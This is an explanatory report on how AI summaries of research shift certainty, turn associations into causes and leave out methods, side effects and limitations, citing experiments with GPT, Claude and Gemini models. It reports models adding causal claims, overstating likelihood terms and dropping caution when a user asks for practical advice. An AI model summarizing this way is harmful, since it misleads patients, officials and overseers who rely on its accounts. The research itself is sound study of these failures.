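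A 20% rate of change per claim can still affect most summaries. If each claim has an independent 20% chance of changing, a summary with five claims has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one changed claim. The results for abstracts are weaker evidence than those for sentences, because no human annotators checked whether the judge matched and compared the claims properly.

### Abstracts can sound surer than the paper

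All these tests measure a rewrite against its source text. If a model is given only the abstract, as often happens when the article is behind a paywall, it can match the abstract's certainty exactly and still sound more certain than the full paper.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether a model reads the same result as stronger in one part of a paper than in another. Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, full articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it, separately for the abstract, discussion and conclusions. It returned all three ratings for about 14,000 articles.

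In six of the eight journals, which covered subjects such as healthcare, chemistry, electronics and agriculture, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The abstract had the highest in some journals, and the conclusions did in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

Grawitch objected that abstracts are too cautious to be the standard for a summary. He was mainly concerned with scope, but in most of these journals the discussion section stated the main claim less firmly than the abstract did. A freer interpretation of a result is therefore not necessarily a more confident one.

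The study doesn't show that models write summaries that sound more certain when they see only the abstract. GPT-OSS had the whole article when it rated each section, and Thelwall didn't ask it to write anything. He used one model and one publisher, MDPI, and chose not to compare the ratings with human ones because he wanted to know how a model interprets the text. The ratings are absolute scores, which Belem and colleagues found too coarse to detect small differences between two sentences. Averages over thousands of articles can reveal such differences, but a reliable difference in averages may be too small to matter in a single summary.

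### Words that stand for numbers

In some reports, words such as "likely" have a defined numerical meaning. The best-known example is the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "very likely" as a probability of 90% to 100%, "likely" as 66% to 100%, "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" as 0% to 33%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and the ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

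The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which describes the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting it as a probability. Replacing "high confidence" with "very likely" in an AI rewrite therefore introduces a new claim, even though the two phrases sound about equally certain.

Other organizations define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% at NATO. A briefing that copies "likely" from both the IPCC and NATO could mislead readers unless it gives each range.

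Readers often interpret probability terms differently from how writers intend them. In a study by David Budescu and his colleagues, members of the public took "very likely" in IPCC statements to mean a 62% probability on average, as reported in Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). That is below even the IPCC's range for "likely". EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a general tendency to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. Showing people the table that converts the terms to probabilities helps only slightly.

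Experts also differ on what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. They may have chosen low numbers because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high.

Language models interpret words like "unlikely" and "possible" fairly close to the way people do on average. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate the probability that each of 11 expressions conveys, from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave most of them slightly higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people take "possible" to mean almost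 no chance and others about even odds, so the human average falls between two different readings.

How a model interprets an expression of uncertainty also depends on the statement around it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 such expressions in statements whose truth they had no way to check. Models gave broadly similar answers, but they assigned the same expression a higher probability when they judged the statement to be true, an effect much larger than in people. A model could therefore treat a scientist's "possibly" as more certain when the claim fits what it learned in training.

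Models can also have trouble putting numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of risk estimates for events such as floods and cancer, and had them choose among the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. They scored each choice using the midpoint of the term's official range. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, while other models were off by 24 to 41. On average, every model overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. Most of the others were small open models, so the gap may reflect model size more than a general trait of language models.

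The same models did worse at describing how certain the estimates were. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the data. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 out of 1 on this task, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. Its score rose to 0.57 when the researchers defined uncertainty by the spread of the estimates.

### What a paraphrase of "likely" can do

Suppose an IPCC report calls longer droughts in a region "likely", and a model rephrases the claim. The last column below gives the median probability that people assigned to each expression in a 2015 survey, as listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

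| Wording | IPCC range | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| likely | 66–100% | 70% |
| probably | none defined | 70% |
| better than even | none defined | 60% |
| highly likely | none defined | 90% |
| almost certain | none defined | 95% |

When a rewrite changes the IPCC's "likely" to "probably", even an overseer who knows the IPCC's scale can no longer recover the official probability range from the text. People read the two words the same way, so a judge of expressed certainty would rightly find no change.

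Replacing "likely" with "highly likely" raises the median probability that readers infer by 20 percentage points. If the model chooses "very likely", which is on the IPCC's scale, the claim still becomes stronger than the source's. Of 100 outcomes that the IPCC correctly calls "likely", as many as 34 might not happen, compared with about 10 for "very likely". If a briefing drops the qualifier and states that droughts "will" get longer, it excludes the possibility that they won't, and an official who relies on it might cancel a plan for that case.

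A paraphrase can also add a probability that the source never gave. One X-ray report described an area of the lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and a model's simplified version called it a sign of "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". In the survey, "highly likely" meant 90%, and a patient might read "strong likelihood" similarly. The radiologist had not called pneumonia that likely or given any figure.

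Keeping the original word preserves the official meaning, but lay readers can still misunderstand it, since the public tends to read "very likely" as about 60%. Budescu (2016) proposed that IPCC authors print the numbers beside the word, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". A model could copy those numbers without needing a synonym. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the figures in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu says some people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers.

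## Do AI summaries turn associations into causes?

Language models turn associations into causes, especially when a user asks for simple wording or practical implications. But the error is often already in the paper. Nearly half of the abstracts in one very large collection used causal wording for data that could not support it. Researchers also disagree about whether avoiding causal words makes a finding clearer.

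### Three claims from one survey

A *cross-sectional* study measures everything at one point in time and does not assign people to groups at random. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* gives the example of a US health survey that records heart disease and gum disease at the same time. The data cannot show which came first, and smoking or poverty could contribute to both.

A shared cause can produce a link. For example, suppose the survey covers 1,000 smokers and 1,000 nonsmokers, and gum disease has no effect on the heart.

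| Group | People with gum disease | Of these, with heart disease | People without gum disease | Of these, with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Nonsmokers | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 130 (16%) | 1,200 | 120 (10%) |

Suppose heart disease is more common among people with gum disease only because more of them smoke. If researchers compare smokers with smokers, the link disappears. But they can adjust in this way only for shared causes that they measured. Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross‐Sectional Studies* that it is also hard to know what to adjust for. In a study that measures everything at one time, a third factor might be a cause of the exposure or a result of it, and adjusting for a result can hide part of a real effect.

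"Gum disease is linked to heart disease" is true of the people in this survey. "Gum disease raises the risk of heart disease" is false, because it means that bad gums would make the same person more likely to have heart disease. "Gum disease should be reduced to protect the heart" assumes that causal effect, and also that treatment would reverse it at a reasonable cost. If a city followed this advice, its residents would have healthier gums, but their rate of heart disease would not fall.

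### Many abstracts already claim causes

Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr, Neil Fasching, Grace Jennings and Duncan Watts measured how often social scientists describe cross-sectional data in causal terms. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, and Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* quotes its abstract. Of 194,631 articles published from 1980 to 2024, an average of 46% used causal wording in the title or abstract. The annual rate has risen from 20% to 60% since 2000.

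The news site Silicon Canals reports that the rate in the study ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research in 2024. The researchers left out study designs that can support causal claims under stated assumptions, so most of these articles had little justification for their causal wording.

A small language model trained on labels from GPT-4o did the coding. Those labels missed some causal wording that expert coders caught, which would make the 46% slightly too low. But when two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had better grounds for causal claims.

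*Narrative License*, from a University of Pennsylvania lab, illustrates the problem with two versions of a finding. In the careful version, undergraduates who used social media more reported slightly higher anxiety. In the overreaching version, social media causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental health disorders among young people. A model that repeats the overreaching version is faithful to its source, even though the study cannot support the claim.

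Reading the whole paper may not reveal the mistake. In a sample of 100 articles, all 25 whose titles or abstracts made an unhedged causal claim repeated it in the full text. Of the 25 whose abstracts were purely descriptive, 11 also made an unhedged causal claim in the full text.

### Readers and GPT-4.1 on the same abstracts

Isch and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,105 US adults who had at least a bachelor's degree. Most participants read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals, in one of four versions. The first kept the original causal wording, and the second had the same content in strictly associational wording. The third added a note to the original saying that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish a cause on its own. The fourth had the note and feedback, labeled as coming from an AI, about problems of interpretation.

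Participants then summarized the study in their own words, and GPT-4.1 summarized the same material. The table shows the share of summaries that made causal claims, according to Silicon Canals.

| Version of the abstract | Readers | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with note and "AI" feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Associational wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

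The researchers warn against using these figures to rank people against models, because the two experiments answer different questions. The last row is the best test of whether a retelling adds a cause, because the reworded abstracts made no causal claim. GPT-4.1 still put one into about nine summaries in ten, and half the readers also added one. With the original wording, GPT-4.1 could reach 99.3% by repeating the abstract. All the abstracts came from published papers, so GPT-4.1 may have seen the causal originals in training, and its rate for new papers could be lower.

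The note reduced GPT-4.1's causal claims far more than the rewording did. In what readers wrote, the rewording reduced causal claims more than the note, which had no statistically significant effect.

When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, the note did lower readers' agreement (β = −0.4, 95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19), as did the associational wording (β = −0.3, −0.43 to −0.07). The researchers call these effects medium-sized, but the answers in every group stayed on the "agree" side of a seven-point scale.

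Readers also answered a less direct question, whether changing one factor would change the other, and no version of the abstract made a significant difference to their answers. Another 218 people answered the questions about their beliefs before and after reading an abstract, and their answers changed only slightly. Reading one causal abstract may therefore do little to change what people believe about the world. The greater risk may be that they pass on a causal claim, since most of those who read the original wording wrote a causal summary.

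### Five models and different requests

In a follow-up, the researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each, with four prompts. Every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did when the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, and also when it asked for real-world significance. Asking for caution lowered the rate in every model except GPT-4.1.

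The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* also reports that findings sound more causal when people ask AI to simplify them or explain their practical implications. A journalist or an official would naturally make these requests. News accounts of the experiment give the direction of these changes but not their size, and include little about how a plain request to summarize compared.

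Giving the models the full article instead of the abstract made no detectable difference, whichever model or prompt the researchers used. This fits the finding that papers whose abstracts make causal claims repeat them in the main text. Access to the full paper is therefore a weak safeguard against this error.

### When a manager asks for advice

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the older models they tested rarely added advice to a plain summary. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested what happens when the user asks for advice. He defines causal caution by three elements in a model's response:

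1. It acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to establish a cause.
2. It names specific obstacles, such as a shared cause, reverse causation or the lack of a control group.
3. It proposes further checks, such as an experiment.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, the average time to write a report fell by 40% after adoption, but other workflow improvements could explain the drop. In the academic condition, Okumura asked the model to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical condition, Okumura gave the model the same data and asked what management should do, with the answer in a form suitable for a meeting.

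Four models answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored them from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required it to give a specific alternative explanation. This test is looser than the three-part definition.

In a second experiment, Okumura collected new practical responses and then gave this reminder: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious responses.

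| Model | Academic | Practical | Practical, after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

In the report-writing scenario, where the user asked, "How should we judge this?", 34 of 40 practical responses were cautious. In the other five scenarios, where the user wanted help proposing, explaining or carrying out a plan, only 1 of 200 was cautious.

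Okumura argues that a drive to be helpful suppresses caution in practical settings. But his experiment can't isolate the effect of the setting, because only the academic prompt told the models to think about causes. The reminder used almost the same words as the academic prompt. A fairer comparison would mention causal relationships in both prompts or neither.

The results show that the models could identify the problems when asked but rarely raised them with someone who wanted help with a plan. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, since a manager who already knows to ask about causes needs the warning less.

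The evidence is also narrow, since all the prompts were in Japanese and concerned one business topic. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores for that model's responses and agreed with 90% of them.

### The dispute over causal wording

Some observational studies justify causal claims, even with a single round of measurement. Baumeister and colleagues point out that people's genes and their parents' education clearly come before their illnesses. Researchers can also use an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the exposure and affects the outcome only through that change. For example, cigarette prices influence how much people smoke. If prices affect tooth loss only through smoking, and nothing else connects the two, researchers can use price differences to test whether smoking makes people lose teeth. A summary that says smoking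 causes tooth loss may then be right, but a checker that objects to every causal word in summaries of observational studies would mark it as an error.

This objection has little force against Isch and colleagues' figures, because they tried to exclude such designs. It is a better argument against a blanket rule like that of the medical journal *JAMA*, which allows causal language only for randomized trials, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*. Authors can still imply causes with the term "risk factor", which appeared in 59 of the 66 articles that paper reviewed. Some authors also treated risk factors as targets for action.

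Journals have reason to be strict about causal claims. Analyses of the large, observational Nurses' Health Study linked estrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Silicon Canals recounts that randomized trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women.

A rule about wording also works only if readers agree on which words are causal, and they don't. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, examined 1,170 nonrandomized studies from 18 leading journals. "Associate" was the main linking word in 46% of the abstracts, while "cause" was the main one in only nine studies. Yet 26 of 47 reviewers, most of them researchers or doctoral students, thought that "associate" had at least some causal implication. The reviewers rated 79% of the full sentences that used the word as at least weakly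 causal.

A figure such as 46% also depends heavily on how strongly the wording must imply a cause for coders to count it. The reviewers judged that 19% of the abstracts strongly implied a cause, 52% did so at least moderately, and 86% at least weakly.

In 44.5% of the 400 abstracts that recommended some action, the recommendation implied a cause more strongly than the reported finding did. Haber and colleagues conclude that policing word choice adds little clarity. They would rather researchers say when they are asking a causal question and let readers judge whether the study's design can answer it.

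Cautious wording can make a weak study look better. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, showed invented abstracts to 142 people, mostly psychology researchers. One abstract had two versions, in which better scientific reasoning in kindergarten either "causes" or "predicted" a higher chance of going to college. Both versions ended by recommending more and better early science teaching. Across the abstracts, participants rated the study's quality 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale when the wording was "predicted" rather than "causes", and they judged the recommendation at least as well supported.

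An AI summary of that abstract could keep both "predicted" and the recommendation and still pass a check for causal wording. A school board could then spend money based on a causal effect that the study never established. If the summary said "causes" instead, it would depart from the abstract's wording but show the assumption behind the recommendation.

The public may not distinguish much between words for association and words for causation. Busch (2026), in *Correlation or causation?*, describes an experiment at Arizona State University about Tylenol and autism. Participants agreed at similar rates that there was "a mere link", that Tylenol "increases risk" and that it "causes" autism, although those with college degrees were less likely to agree with "causes". Agreement rates alone can't show whether participants read the three phrases as equivalent or whether nearly everyone who believed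 in a link also believed in a cause.

Wording still makes some difference. In Isch and colleagues' experiment, associational wording reduced the share of readers who wrote causal summaries from 71% to 50%, more than the note about the study's design did. This supports keeping "is associated with" in an AI summary when the source uses it, but it doesn't refute Haber and colleagues, because half the readers still inferred a cause. The experiment didn't test associational wording and the note together, so it can't show whether combining them would work better.

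## What do AI summaries leave out, and can the reader tell?

AI summaries of medical studies tend to keep the topic and the main result but drop details of the methods and statistics. Someone who reads only the summary usually can't tell what is missing. Researchers have measured what is omitted from trial abstracts and hospital records, but apparently no one has published a count of how often AI summaries for the public include the original's limitations or certainty ratings.

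### A correct summary that misleads

Suppose a trial report reads as follows:

> For 12 weeks, 400 adults with chronic back pain took either the new drug or a placebo. On a ten-point scale, pain fell by 2.1 points with the drug and 1.2 with the placebo. Dizziness affected 18% of people on the drug and 4% on the placebo. We excluded people over 65. The drug's manufacturer funded the trial.

A model summarizes a clinical trial in one sentence: "In a 12-week trial of 400 adults with chronic back pain, a new drug relieved pain better than a placebo."

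All of that is true, but a 72-year-old with back pain would not learn that dizziness was more than four times as common on the drug, or that nobody their age took it in the trial. An insurer would not learn that the drug beat the placebo by only 0.9 points out of ten. Neither would learn that the manufacturer paid for the trial, which is a reason to look for independent trials.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a case that a rehabilitation clinician posted on an online forum for doctors. A hospital had sent the clinician an AI-generated discharge summary that was well written but uninformative. It listed the patient's new drugs but left out why doctors had chosen an unusual mix of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician noticed the gaps because they knew what a discharge summary should explain, but the patient's family might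 have missed them.

Good writing can also make a text seem complete. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, reviewers listed an "absence of errors and omissions" among the features of summaries they suspected an AI had written. They may have been right about those summaries, but it would be risky to assume that other AI summaries are as accurate and complete.

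### How researchers measure omissions

A checker can look for invented claims by searching the source for support for each sentence of a summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no sentence to check. To look for omissions, the checker first has to decide what the summary should have included.

One way to measure what a summary leaves out is to list the source's key points and count how many the summary includes. If the key points of the back-pain trial are its main result, the size of the effect, the dizziness, the age limit and the funding, the summary keeps one of five, or 20%.

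Another method is to write questions that the source answers and measure the share that the summary also answers, which *LongSumEval* (2026) calls coverage. For a drug trial, the questions might be how long the trial lasted, whether the drug beat the placebo, by how much, what the side effects were and who could not take part. A summary that answers two of these five questions has 40% coverage.

The second score is higher only because one of the questions asks about the trial's length, which hardly matters to most readers. Any such score depends on who wrote the list, and a missing side effect lowers it as much as a missing date. According to *Preserving What Matters* (2026), question scores also tend to be higher because a summary only has to give enough information to answer a question, not state a particular fact.

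To test whether a summary includes a particular fact, Karkehabadi and colleagues change that fact in the source, for example from 18% to 30%, and leave the summary as it was. They then measure how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should change more if the summary includes the fact. They tried this on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered the fact and the other omitted it. The method gives a useful signal, but the result also depends on the summary's wording, so it isn't a direct measure of whether the fact is there.

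### What disappears from trial abstracts

*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) studied what GPT-4 lost when it simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials for lay readers. Annotators with training in linguistics compared each simplified text with the original. They imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, wrote questions that the simplified text left open, and answered them from the original. They wrote 1,000 questions, nearly ten per abstract, even though the simplified texts were only about 13% shorter.

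Only 25.9% of the questions were about information that GPT-4 had deleted, while the other 74.1% were about information it had made too vague. In one trial, people did arm-cranking exercise while electrical stimulation worked their leg muscles, and this improved the function of the arm's main artery. GPT-4 wrote that it could improve "arm function", which a patient might take to mean a stronger arm. A checker who looked only for missing topics would probably have let this pass.

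The summaries lost the most from the methods section, which readers need to judge a study. About 42% of the questions concerned that section, and only 3.5% concerned the conclusions.

Models were poor at finding these losses. When Trienes and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task as the human annotators, it found, at least in part, about 32% of the losses the annotators had identified. A system that split the original into small facts and checked each one found 43%, but it also wrote many more questions than people did. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost information, so there is no single correct list to test a model against.

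*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method to find out what models leave out first. Thirteen models summarized 200 trial abstracts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers checked how fully each summary answered 21 questions that apply to most trials. The focus of the study and the condition being treated appeared even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries contained 81% of the information needed to answer the questions and LLaMA 3.1's contained 71%, even though the abstracts averaged only 290 words.

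The models' priorities differed from those of experts. Three physicians each rated the question about significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance. The models gave it a 4 when asked, but what they kept in their summaries implied a score of 2.5. Across four types of text, the correlation between what models kept and what experts rated as important averaged 0.24. The low correlation partly reflects disagreement among the experts, whose ratings of the trial questions had a correlation of 0.46 with one another.

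Each model also kept nearly the same things every time, so asking it for another summary is unlikely to restore what the first one left out. The newest model in this study was GPT-4o, from August 2024, and current models may keep different things.

One-sentence summaries have the least room to state a study's limits. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 short summaries that researchers had written of other papers, usually for annotated bibliographies. The summaries averaged 25 words, while the papers' abstracts averaged 192. They then had five open models summarize the same abstracts, with the length of the human summary as a guide.

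People and models both took most of their words from the results. Lyu and Ke did not count caveats, so their study doesn't show how many the summaries kept. Four of the five models went well over the target length, but the extra words did not make their summaries easier to follow. Summaries from all five scored as harder to read than the abstracts. The readability formulas penalize long sentences, which may exaggerate the difference.

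### Harms, limitations and certainty ratings

AI summaries of clinical trials can leave out side effects because the abstracts they summarize don't mention them. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that models kept information about side effects fairly consistently, but only 26% of the trial abstracts contained any. Some of the other trials may have had no harms to report, but for the rest, the abstract had already left them out. This matters for services such as *Trial Files*, a newsletter in which a language model summarizes trial abstracts for doctors (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026).

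Limitations are often missing too. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites an earlier survey of leading journals in which only 1% of articles mentioned limitations in the abstract or in a dedicated section. In another survey, 27% of biomedical papers did not discuss limitations. Reporting may have improved since then, but authors still leave out a lot. In the 2,700 papers that Al Azher and colleagues collected from a major AI conference in 2022 and 2023, authors stated six or seven limitations per paper on average, and peer reviewers raised another 10 to 12.

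Models also leave out limitations stated in the source. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists check AI answers about their own papers, one answer didn't mention that the computation required grew exponentially, which was the main limitation and the cause of the others.

People who build a summarizing tool can accidentally remove harms when they choose what text to give it. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 trials for clinicians, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. They did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and much better on balancing good and bad findings, averaging 2.71.

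The second score is less reassuring than it looks because the models saw only seven fields from a trial registry: the title, a short description, the trial phase, the number of participants, the treatments, the main outcomes and the results. Side effects, who could take part and funding had no separate fields, and these are the same details that the back-pain summary left out. A model could therefore describe the record accurately and still omit a warning that a patient needed.

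Certainty ratings are especially easy to lose in plain language because a few words may convey the whole rating. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, suggests wordings for different levels of certainty in its plain-language summaries. According to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, a large effect with high-certainty evidence becomes "causes a large reduction", while very low certainty becomes "It is unclear if" the treatment has an effect. If a model drops "It is unclear if", readers will mistake a very uncertain effect for a finding.

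### Omissions in patient records

In AI summaries of medical records, omissions are often more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in Kahl and colleagues' study of 147 AI chart summaries found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The gap was much smaller in an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, where 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

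AI can also leave out more than it invents when it extracts data from research papers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, OpenAI's o3-mini made 164 extraction errors. In 83 of these, it omitted information that was in the source, and in 14 it invented information. Some of the omitted information may have been in graphs, which the model wasn't trained to read.

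In Asgari and colleagues' study of medical notes, omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major. If the same shares were major in the 147 chart summaries, the summaries would contain about eight major omissions and two major hallucinations. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different kinds of records, but it suggests that omissions can be the bigger problem even when most are harmless.

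Lin and colleagues built a tool that finds omissions in AI summaries without comparing them to human-written ones. They trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the tool picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The tool flags any that are missing.

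A tool flagged sentences that 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro may have wrongly left out, and two doctors reviewed the top ten for each summary. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions. When a language model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3. The real number of omissions could be higher, because the doctors saw only ten candidates from each method, or lower if both doctors had to agree. The check costs 3 to 13 cents per summary and takes less than 20 seconds, so hospitals could run it routinely. But because the tool learned from doctors' past summaries, it will tend to treat whatever doctors habitually leave out as unimportant.

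Ratings by patients are unlikely to reveal what a summary leaves out. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, found that 387 of the 508 people who assessed the simplified reports were laypeople. They are the right people to judge whether a text is clear, but most could not be expected to notice a missing finding.

### Why no summary suits every reader

*Lossless* compression makes a file smaller by removing only repetition, so a computer can rebuild the original exactly. *Lossy* compression permanently discards some detail, as when a phone shrinks a photo before sending it. The smaller photo may be clear enough to recognize a friend but too blurred to read a street sign. *Musical beauty and information compression* explains that how much loss is acceptable depends on what the receiver wants to do.

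The Canadian Association of Radiologists set different limits on image compression for different scans and parts of the body, according to *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*. The association also specified that its research did not cover images for computer-aided diagnosis, because a scan that is clear enough for a doctor might not be clear enough for software. AI summaries rarely come with a similar statement of which uses they are suitable for.

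A summary also loses information, so the best one of a given length is the one whose omissions harm the reader least. Suppose the back-pain summary has room for one more detail. The table gives invented scores for how much each omission would harm each of two readers.

| Missing detail | Patient aged 72 | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| More dizziness on the drug | 8 | 5 |
| Nobody over 65 took part | 6 | 3 |
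| Advantage of only 0.9 points | 3 | 9 |
| Funding by the manufacturer | 1 | 2 |

The patient's summary should include the detail about dizziness, and omitting the other three details then causes a total harm of 10. The insurer's summary should include the size of the effect, which also leaves a total harm of 10. If both readers have to share one summary, dizziness is the best detail to include, but this raises the insurer's harm from 10 to 14. To avoid that increase, even a more capable model would have to write a longer summary or know who is reading.

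Comparing several summaries can help readers notice omissions. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found that different models gave different views of the same financial source. They propose generating several versions and checking the points of disagreement against the original. This can catch a missing detail only if at least one version includes it. The models that summarized trial abstracts had broadly similar priorities, so it may be common for every model to drop the same detail.

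### Reporting what a summary has removed

Biomedical ethics researchers Giovanni Spitale and Federico Germani proposed in *eLife* in October 2026 that AI tools should report how much information a summary removed and how easily a reader can recover it. The title of their paper, *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, refers to Douglas Adams's joke about a computer that gives 42 as the answer to a question nobody remembers.

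They express the value of a summary of length L as V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the summary, and C is the attention it takes to read. Shortening a long text at first raises its value, because C falls faster than R. But below some length, which they call L*, the text no longer includes the conditions that make its claims valid, so U collapses and V falls too.

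L* depends on the reader and the question. One sentence about the back-pain trial may be enough for a researcher deciding whether to open the paper, but not for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. The formula illustrates the argument and is not a measured law. Its sudden collapse in usefulness may be too simple, because each missing detail in the table above adds some harm, so usefulness would fall in steps.

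Spitale and Germani worry most about reuse. A researcher might save a summary made for screening papers, and a colleague might later paste it into a treatment guideline without knowing what it was for. Because the summary was fine for its original purpose, neither better models nor checking each summary against its source would prevent the mistake. They stress that this is a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked an AI summary from its first use to its last.

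One objection is that the alternative to a summary is often reading nothing, so even a flawed summary could be an improvement. Spitale and Germani accept this argument for tasks such as screening, where the reader mainly needs to know the direction of a finding. They think it fails when someone will use the finding itself, because the conditions under which the finding holds are part of what the study found.

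They propose three measures that a tool could report without knowing the reader's question:

- *Coverage* is the share of the summary's claims that link to a source. This differs from coverage in *LongSumEval*, which is about how much of the source survives.
- *Depth* is how much effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage behind it. A link to a 40-page report is much less useful than a link to the right paragraph.
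- *Warrant* is whether that passage supports the claim.

Current tools seem to do worst on warrant. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models working as research agents, in which over 94% of links worked but only 39% to 77% of the cited sources supported the claim. When agents made 150 searches instead of two, support fell by about 42%, although the links still worked and the sources stayed on topic.

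These measures would make it easier to check what a summary includes, but none measures what it leaves out. The one-sentence back-pain summary could get a perfect score on all three if it linked to the sentence with the pain results. The reader would learn about the dizziness only by following the link and reading on, and the summary gives them no reason to do that.

Counting omissions would require a list of what the summary should include. The right list depends on the reader, which is the problem Spitale and Germani wanted to avoid. For medical trials, a short standard list of side effects, excluded groups, effect size and funding might be a reasonable compromise. A tool could state whether the source reports each item and whether the summary includes it. The 72-year-old would then at least know that there were side effects to ask about.

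## What happens to technical terms when AI explains one field to another?

When AI explains one field to another, the riskiest terms are familiar words with a special meaning. Language models misread these more often than words they have never seen, unless they are given the source's definition. Few studies directly measure whether an AI explanation changes a term's meaning. Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether models understand terms and whether readers benefit from the explanations.

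### Three ways a term can go wrong

Readers from another field can take a technical term in its everyday sense. Suppose 10,000 people take a drug and 10,000 take a placebo, and blood pressure falls by half a point more on the drug. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, this difference is "statistically significant", because if the drug had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance in only about 2% of such trials. If a model then writes that "the drug significantly lowers blood pressure", an official may picture a large drop, even though half a point hardly matters to any one patient.

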